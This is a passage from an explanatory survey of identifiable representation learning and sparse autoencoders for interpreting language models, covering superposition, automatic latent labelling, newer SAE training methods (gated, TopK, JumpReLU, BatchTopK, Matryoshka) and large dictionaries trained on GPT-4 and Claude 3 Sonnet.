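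Suppose two latents have variances 4 and 1 in class A and 1 and 4 in class B, with equally many inputs from each class. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives new latents with a covariance of 1.5 in class A and −1.5 in class B. The covariances cancel over the whole dataset, so the mixed latents look uncorrelated, but they violate the assumption that latents are independent within each class. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that if the distributions vary enough between classes, the latents are identifiable up to a linear transformation. Often only the order of the latents and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each remain undetermined. If only the averages differ between classes, the latents can remain linearly mixed.

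Other methods use weaker supervision, such as pairs of images that share some factors, altered copies of the same image, or successive moments in a video.

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, need no such information. Their sparse VAE assumes that each measurement depends on only a few latents, as a film's rating might depend on a few genres. During training, the model learns a mask for each measurement that switches off the other latents. The latents are identifiable if each has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone and in the same way, even if nobody knows which measurements are the anchors. Rotating the code would make the anchors depend on several latents, which the mask discourages.

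In a test with seven measurements and two factors whose correlation was 0.6, the sparse VAE started with five latents, switched off three and recovered both factors. An ordinary VAE recovered only one. Because the factors were normally distributed, the restriction on the decoder, not the prior, made it possible to recover them. The method does not suit photographs, where any pixel can show part of any object.

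### Other assumptions about the decoder, 2026

VAEs happen to favour latents with perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues made this an explicit assumption and proved that it makes the latents identifiable without labels, even if the factors are correlated, as long as every combination of factor values can occur. The proof also assumes that varying several factors together reveals no structure beyond what appears when they vary one at a time.

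Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field, which can be described by its distances along the two sides or by its distance and angle from a corner. In both descriptions, changing one value moves the ball at right angles to changing the other. But only the distances along the sides can occur in every combination, because the largest distance from the corner is possible at just one angle. On a field shaped like a quarter of a ring, the same rule would favour distance and angle.

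In 720 training runs on artificial data, models with and without the constraint fitted the data equally well, but only those with the constraint came close to recovering the factors. This finding is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns decoders without such restrictions, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the theorem. The artificial data was also designed to satisfy their assumptions.

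Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume instead that equal steps in the code change the output by nearly equal amounts. They distinguish between learning the same code in every training run and learning one that matches the true factors. If the decoder nearly preserves distances, the codes from separate runs differ only by a rotation and a small error, and linear ICA can remove the rotation if the latents are independent and non-Gaussian. For the code to match the true factors, the process that generated the data must also nearly preserve distances.

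Nelson and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder with an L2 penalty on the weights, then applied ICA. Over four image datasets, this method's average score for keeping factors in separate latents was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.39 without ICA. It did worse than β-VAE at confining each factor to a single latent, scoring 0.40 against 0.55. Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the penalty strength, so their comparison does not show how to recognise a good run without labels.

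They also applied ICA to the codes of a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. They tested whether a classifier could use the result to detect that a gene had been altered, on plates of cells it had not seen in training. For all six genes, the classifier was more accurate with ICA than with the original codes, and a random rotation of the codes did worse than ICA.

### What the theorem means for sparse codes

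A sparse prior alone is not enough to avoid Locatello and colleagues' theorem. The Laplace distribution, which corresponds to an L1 penalty, has a density, so the theorem applies to it when the latents are independent and the decoder can be any nonlinear function. Another code that mixes those latents then fits the data equally well.

The theorem does not rule out recovery with a linear decoder, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Mixing non-Gaussian latents undetectably requires a nonlinear transformation, like the one that turned (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82), and a linear decoder cannot undo it. A matrix can also mix latents, but this is detectable because a latent that combines two sparse ones is active more often than either one. The proof also assumes that each latent has a density, which is not true of a latent that is exactly zero for most inputs.

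Whether a sparse code is identifiable depends on the recovery conditions for dictionaries, such as how much the atoms overlap and how many are active at once. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that some dictionaries do not determine a unique code even when the atoms are fixed. A second encoder can activate different latents for some inputs while staying within the same limit on how many are active.

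Positive results need stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the features in the extreme case where almost every input contains at most one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability even when the number of features is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions, if each input contains only a limited number of features and the data meet further conditions. These theorems assume that sparse features generated the data, so they cannot show that a language model's activation vectors have this structure.

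## Sparse autoencoders applied to the inside of language models, 2015 to 2023

Makhzani and Frey judged their sparse codes by how well a classifier could recognise digits from them. From 2015, researchers working on language began to compute sparse codes for vectors that another network had already learned, because they wanted a code that people could read. Success is harder to measure here, because a good code would have one latent for each thing the other network represents, and nobody has a list of those things to compare it with.

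### Splitting word vectors into meanings

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn a vector for each word, usually a few hundred numbers long, from the words that often appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the individual coordinates rarely have a clear meaning. In one set of vectors, the words that scored highest on a single coordinate included "combat", "guard", "bow" and "trim".

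Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to expand GloVe word vectors from 300 coordinates to 3,000, of which 91 per cent were zero. The average score on seven language tasks rose from 76.2 to 79.4. To test whether the new coordinates were easier to interpret, they showed three judges sets of five words, four that ranked highest on one coordinate and one that ranked low on it, and asked them to pick the word that didn't belong. The judges averaged 57 per cent correct with the original vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test covered only the coordinates with the most variance, so the typical coordinate may have been harder to interpret.

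Many words have several meanings, and Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what happens to their vectors. If 70 per cent of the occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and 30 per cent to drawn matches, their theory predicts

v(tie) ≈ 0.7 v(clothing sense) + 0.3 v(match sense)

They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single invented words and training GloVe on the altered text. The cosine similarity between the learned and predicted vectors averaged 0.91 with 1,000 such pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

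The formula alone doesn't determine the senses, because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to v(tie). Arora and colleagues therefore applied sparse coding to all words at once, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. With so few atoms, words have to share them, so an atom for clothing can serve "tie", "shoe" and "jacket".

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search with an autoencoder in *SPINE* (2017). They trained it to denoise GloVe and word2vec vectors through a sparse code. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes SPINE's loss as combining the reconstruction error with two terms that encourage sparsity, one by limiting each latent's average activity and the other by pushing its values towards 0 or 1.

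### Tokens, neurons and the residual stream

GloVe gives "tie" the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model computes a new vector for each occurrence, based on the text so far. Such a model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with one hidden layer that works on each position separately and adds its output to the residual stream. The hidden units of the MLP are called MLP neurons. Their nonlinear function is often the ReLU, which outputs max(0, a) for an input a. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score,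 or logit, for every possible next token.

Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied sparse coding to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned a single dictionary for the vectors from all layers, allowed only non-negative latents, and interpreted each atom from the passages where it was most active.

A dictionary is useful because the individual coordinates of a model's activations are often hard to interpret. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect them to mean anything, because the model could mix them with any invertible matrix and undo this in later weights, just as a linear autoencoder can. MLP neurons are more likely to be interpretable, because the ReLU acts on each one separately and so distinguishes these axes from others. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*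 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Storing more features than dimensions

One possible explanation is superposition. If a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, it can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A neuron then takes part in several features at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this when the features are sparse. Their networks squeeze n features into a vector h with only m dimensions and then try to recover them:

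h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The network is itself an autoencoder that compresses a long, sparse list of features into a dense code, h, which has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. A sparse autoencoder trained on h has to recover the original list.

Suppose the biases are zero and three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then h is (1, 0). Its overlaps with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU changes the two errors of −0.5 to 0, so the output matches the original feature strengths of 1, 0 and 0.

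If the first two features are both active with strength 1, h is (0.5, 0.87) and the overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network recovers the right pair, but at half strength. If the first feature stays at 1 and the second has strength 0.4, the overlaps are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the network does not recover the second feature. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel and h is zero.

The overlap is worthwhile only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is active independently with probability p and strength 1, the triangle has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always outputting the average value, p, for the third has an error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, the error is 0.0165 for the triangle and 0.09 for the alternative. The two are equal at p = 1/3, and above that the triangle is worse.

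When features were dense, the trained networks stored only the m most important ones, much like PCA. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them and arranged their directions in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In 2026, other researchers challenged the idea that superposition makes neurons unreadable.

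Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to build language models without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only in A, the model can predict the next token perfectly there but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron therefore reduces the loss more by responding to two contexts than by responding to one. This persuaded the researchers to analyse a model's activations after training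 instead of changing the model itself.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* became the standard starting point. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

and training minimises

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ]

The latents cannot be negative, so the L1 penalty is their sum. The columns of W_d are the atoms, and training keeps each at length 1. Otherwise, shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The bias b_d lets the dictionary describe how an activation vector differs from a typical one, instead of describing the whole vector. From here on, SAE means a sparse autoencoder of this general kind, trained on the activation vectors of another network.

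The encoder and decoder have separate weights, which helps when atoms overlap. In the triangle, an encoder that uses the atom (1, 0) to detect the first feature gives a value 0.5 too low whenever the second is active too. If it uses (1, 0.58) instead, which is perpendicular to the second atom, the value is correct. The third feature then interferes more, so the change helps only if the first feature occurs more often with the second than with the third. Bricken and colleagues found similar offsets in their trained encoders. When Neel Nanda replicated their work on another small model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

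Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to the iterative search of classical sparse coding, partly because an SAE scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a search might be powerful enough to recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as one at separating overlapping directions.

Dead latents were again a problem. At four points during training, the program replaced the atom of each latent that had been inactive for 12,500 steps with a new one copied from an activation vector. It chose these vectors at random, strongly favoring those that the SAE reconstructed badly. Aharon and colleagues had used a similar rule for dictionaries in 2006.

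### Recovering features that are known in advance

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI company Conjecture, tested SAEs on artificial data whose features were known, a check SAEs had to pass before anyone could trust them on a language model. They published the results in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated random feature directions and added up a few at a time to make artificial activation vectors. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. A later walkthrough, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, gives the sizes as 512 features in 256 dimensions, with roughly five active at once.

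For each true feature, the researchers found the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities across features. To their slight surprise, a simple SAE recovered almost all the features. The L1 penalty had to be between about 0.03 and 0.3 when the dictionary was the correct size. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also worked, but they needed stronger penalties. When the penalty was too weak, the reconstruction error was low but the atoms were wrong. Denoising autoencoders also recovered the features, but the amount of noise needed more careful tuning than the L1 penalty did.

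Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for other signs of success. In the artificial data, dead latents appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large, and the loss stayed nearly flat over the best range of penalties. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed most when the smaller one had the right size. None of these signs was clear in a language model with 31 million weights. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different atoms. Sharkey later wrote that these SAEs had probably not been trained for long enough. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions, because readers had taken it too seriously.

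Success on artificial data depends on how realistic the data are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the usual experiments with artificial data too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, and offer a larger benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, with correlated and hierarchical features.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces thousands of numbered latents without names. A person can label one by reading the passages in which it is most active, but this is too slow for a whole dictionary. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had language models write and test such labels for neurons, and SAE researchers adopted the method. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

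1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a description.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 with five other strong fragments and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
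4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's score.

A perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

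Using only the strongest examples makes latents and neurons look more consistent than they are. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 9 on Korean text and about 4 on citations. All of its 20 strongest fragments might be Korean, and GPT-4 would reasonably describe it as a neuron for Korean text. A test with strong and random fragments might not reveal the mistake, because it mainly measures whether the description distinguishes high activations from zero.

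Testing on random fragments alone avoids this bias but can miss rare latents. Ten fragments contain 640 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 has only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in them. When Cunningham and colleagues used this method, all scores fell considerably, although SAE latents still did better than the alternatives.

Bricken and colleagues instead divided each latent's activations into equal intervals from zero to the maximum and sampled from all of them to write and test its description. They also tested each description against the latent's effect on the output. A language model used the description to predict whether particular tokens were likely to come next. The predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for SAE latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

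### Two studies from 2023

Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. worked in parallel and published within a month of each other. Their studies differed mainly in the part of the model they examined and the amount of data they used.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 70 and 410 million weights | A transformer with a single layer |
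| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 MLP neurons |
| Latents | From half to eight times the number of dimensions | 512 to 131,072 |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Shared | Separate |

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues' automatic scores were far higher for SAE latents than for the residual stream's coordinates or for random, PCA or ICA directions. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was barely better in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, and also that late latents may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. Their SAEs worked poorly on MLP neurons. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons,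 fewer than half the latents were active often enough to score.

Bricken and colleagues did not fully trust automatic scores, so one of them scored a sample by hand without knowing which items were neurons and which were latents. He rated 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, according to how confident, specific and consistent an interpretation he could find. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent interval scored 12. The researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, and more than half of the latent intervals met that standard. The sampled latents came from a dictionary of 4,096, excluding 168 that were dead and 292 that were almost never active.

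One latent was active mainly on Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98 per cent for strong activations and 25 per cent for the weakest, so the label "Arabic script" fits the strong activations much better. No single neuron was active mainly on Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a tiny part.

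Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for it, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three, an example of feature splitting. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it responded to could be decoded into ordinary text.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained a separate SAE on it. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it less likely that the latents are accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same text, so the match might reflect the text more than how the models process it.

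To separate the two, the researchers randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Its latents had a higher median automatic score than those from the trained model. Many were active on exactly one token, such as "file", which makes them easy to describe. Human scores favoured the trained model, partly because they also reflected the latents' effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similar automatic scores for random and trained transformers, and recommended routinely comparing against random models. A high automatic score therefore shows that someone can describe when a latent is active, but not that the latent reflects anything the model has learned.

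### Testing what the latents do

Experiments that change the latents provide better evidence. An SAE is trained only on activation vectors, with no information about how they affect the output. If changing a latent alters the output in a way that fits its label, the training objective cannot have produced that match.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether latents affect a model's output in two ways. When they subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the MLP activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held a latent at a high value while the model generated text, the text changed to match the latent's label. Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent for apostrophes from the residual stream, and the score for the token "s", which often follows an apostrophe, fell the most.

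They also tested whether a few latents could account for a whole behaviour. After "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on this kind of sentence and on a version with a different name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob. They then copied the values of selected latents from the second run into the first:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

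Here zⱼ is a latent's value in the original run, z̄ⱼ is its value in the run with Vanessa, and dⱼ is its atom. The fewer latents that had to be copied before the model predicted the new name, the more precisely the dictionary had located the behaviour. SAE latents needed fewer changes than principal components or a dictionary trained without the L1 penalty. But the sparsest dictionaries could not complete the change, because their reconstructions left out too much.

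The information missing from an SAE's reconstruction affects the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a large loss of accuracy. They also found that reconstruction improved smoothly as they allowed more active latents, with no sudden change that would indicate a correct level of sparsity. They took this as some evidence that there is no single right way to divide the activations into sparse features.

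In the one-layer transformer, replacing the MLP activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents did 21 per cent as much damage as removing the MLP, so the SAE recovered 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues think these figures overstate the SAEs' performance, because a model does especially badly when its MLP is suddenly removed. In informal experiments, a new transformer trained with a much smaller MLP recovered a similar share.

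Larger models would need much larger dictionaries. For an MLP with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would have about 20 billion weights, and training it might cost more than training the language model. Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues worked, was optimistic, and its announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* describes the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Sharkey, who had supervised Cunningham and colleagues, doubted that scale was the only problem. In a later comment on the interim report, he wrote that SAEs find separable directions in the activations, but that these are probably not the features that matter most to how the network works.

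## Larger dictionaries and better training, from 2024

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how SAEs select their active latents and trained dictionaries up to 256 times as large as the largest in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Most of the changes replaced the L1 penalty, which makes codes sparse but also distorts them.

### What the L1 penalty does to an active latent

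Suppose an input consists of a single atom of length 1 at strength x. The SAE chooses the latent z that minimises

(x − z)² + cz

The slope of this expression is −2(x − z) + c, which is zero at z = x − c/2. With c = 1, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.5, a feature of strength 1 as 0.5, and any feature of strength 0.5 or less as 0. This reduction in strength, which also occurs in sparse coding, is called shrinkage.

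Dead latents became a bigger problem as dictionaries grew. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without preventive measures.

The one-pass encoder also remained less accurate than a search for the best code. To measure part of this gap, Gao and colleagues kept the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the activation values that minimized reconstruction error. The error fell noticeably, so the encoder's values for the latents it had selected were inaccurate. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the corrected values were larger on average, as expected from shrinkage.

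### The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

More active latents usually mean a smaller reconstruction error, so a single error figure is a poor measure of a training method. Researchers therefore train several SAEs with each method, at different levels of sparsity, and plot the error against the average L0. One method beats another if its error is smaller at every L0.

Many studies also replace the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, as Bricken and colleagues did with their one-layer transformer. The share of the language model's loss recovered is

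1 − (loss with reconstructions − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "zeros" means replacing the activation vectors with zeros. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with reconstructions is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, the SAE recovers 98 per cent.

A better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not guarantee a more informative dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an atom for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent but reveal no structure.

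### Separating detection from strength

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the encoder's work in two. One part, the gate, decides whether a latent is active, and the other estimates how strongly:

gateᵢ = 1 if wᵢ·(x − b_d) + bᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

zᵢ = gateᵢ × ReLU(e^(rᵢ) wᵢ·(x − b_d) + mᵢ)

Both parts use the same direction wᵢ, but each has its own bias, and rᵢ rescales the strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the total inside the gate, so it no longer reduces the strength.

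The gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, so back-propagation gets no useful gradient from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction error to the loss, computed by giving the decoder the positive totals inside the gates in place of the latents. This trains the gates to detect features that help reconstruction. The second error does not update the decoder, and results were worse when it did.

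In tests on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, gated SAEs at many places in the models needed only half as many active latents as standard SAEs to recover the same share of the loss. The standard SAEs had 50 per cent more latents to make up for needing less compute to train. People who rated latents without knowing which kind of SAE they came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

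Fixing shrinkage explained only a small part of this improvement. When the researchers took a standard SAE, froze its directions and learned new scales and biases for its latents, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also led to worse encoder directions or worse atoms.

### A fixed number of active latents

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether and returned to the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013:

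z = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

With TopK, researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for the penalty strength that produces it. TopK clearly beat the standard SAE on the trade-off curve and was about as good as the gated SAE. Its active latents showed no systematic shrinkage.

To prevent dead latents, Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its atom and added an auxiliary loss:

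1. Mark every latent that has been inactive for 10 million tokens as dead.
2. Calculate the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the 512 dead latents with the largest values and use their atoms to form an estimate ê of the missing part.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

Dead latents thus receive a training signal again, which pushes them to represent what the active latents miss. The auxiliary loss increases computation by about 10 per cent. With both measures, only 7 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

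TopK can adapt too closely to one value of k. When Gao and colleagues used more active latents after training, the error improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k active latents, at one eighth of the weight, largely solved this, though it made the SAE slightly worse at k itself.

### Learned thresholds

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens surely carry more information than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold θ instead:

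JumpReLU(a) = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a standard ReLU, weak false alarms can be removed only by lowering the bias, which also lowers every correct value. Suppose a latent's total is 2 when its feature is present and 0.4 when it is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false alarm but also reduces the correct value from 2 to 1.5. Setting totals below a threshold of 0.5 to zero instead removes the false alarm and leaves the correct value at 2.

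The JumpReLU loss penalises L0 rather than the sum of the latents:

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L0 ]

In the one-dimensional example, keeping a latent at its exact value now adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds x². The best threshold is therefore √λ. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 stays at 2, and a feature of strength 0.8 becomes 0.

The thresholds are hard to learn because raising one from 0.90 to 0.91 affects an input only if the latent's total lies between those values. The gradient for a single input is therefore almost always zero. But over many inputs, some totals fall in that interval, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from totals in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if dropping these borderline activations reduces the L0 penalty more than it increases reconstruction error, and lowers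 it otherwise.

On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, JumpReLU beat gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK. Five people rated latents from all three kinds as similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents active on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of each dictionary. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over earlier methods.

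### Sharing latents across a batch

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number of active latents vary from token to token while fixing the average at k. For a batch of n activation vectors, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest latent activations across the whole batch.

Suppose k = 2, the atoms are perpendicular, and two inputs have latent values of (5, 4, 3) and (1, 0.5, 0.2). TopK keeps the two largest values from each input and drops 3 and 0.2, which adds 9.04 to the squared error. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both inputs, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which adds only 0.29. In the framework of *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK is equivalent to setting a separate penalty per active latent for each input, whereas BatchTopK uses the same penalty for the whole batch.

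After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. In one dictionary, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. The token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information, used very few.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also outperformed JumpReLU on every measure on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but the language model predicted text better with JumpReLU's reconstructions except at the sparsest setting, k = 16. A reconstruction with lower squared error therefore does not always preserve more of the information the model uses. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*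 (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

### Nested dictionaries

Even with a better way of selecting latents, a larger dictionary can still replace general latents with narrow ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate latent responded to it instead, an instance of feature absorption.

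Sparsity encourages this. If the atom for "Lily" also contains the direction for female words, one active latent can do the work of two. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, removes much of the advantage by adding up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

L = average of Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for female words but not the one for "Lily", the general latent has to stay active on "Lily" to keep the first error small. Later latents can then add detail. The nesting also orders the latents from general to specific, somewhat as PCA orders its coordinates by importance.

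Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which specific features occurred only together with more general ones. In a standard SAE, the general latents were inactive whenever a specific one was active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features with little overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, it showed much less absorption than other SAEs but explained slightly less of the variance. It therefore does worse on the usual trade-off curve, although its latents are arguably easier to use.

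### Scaling laws and 16 million latents on GPT-4

Researchers planning a large SAE need to know how much a bigger dictionary will help. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on the residual stream of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and fitted a formula for the share of the variance left unexplained by n latents with k active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

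Only the first part depends on n, and it falls as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for 1 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The error would not fall below about 0.20, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

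The training data must grow too, though more slowly than the dictionary. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary required about 57 per cent more tokens. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

The largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens, too few to finish training. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. As with the one-layer transformer, this figure overstates the SAE's performance, because it is measured against removing the activations entirely, which does a lot of damage. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the result with the loss of smaller models, and found that GPT-4 with reconstructed activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent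 of GPT-4's computation.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on the other tests too, such as whether turning off one latent affected only a few output tokens. But many latents, especially those from GPT-4, still responded to several unrelated things. The experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short for GPT-4's more interesting behaviour to appear.

### Up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet

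Meanwhile, Anthropic had applied SAEs to its publicly available model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They kept the L1 penalty but weighted each latent in it by the length of its atom, instead of fixing the atoms' length. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

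| Latents | Dead at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% |
| 4 million | 35% |
| 34 million | 65% |

The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

One of the features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated on descriptions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 passages matched the feature's label, and those with strong activations consistently matched it. The feature also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions.

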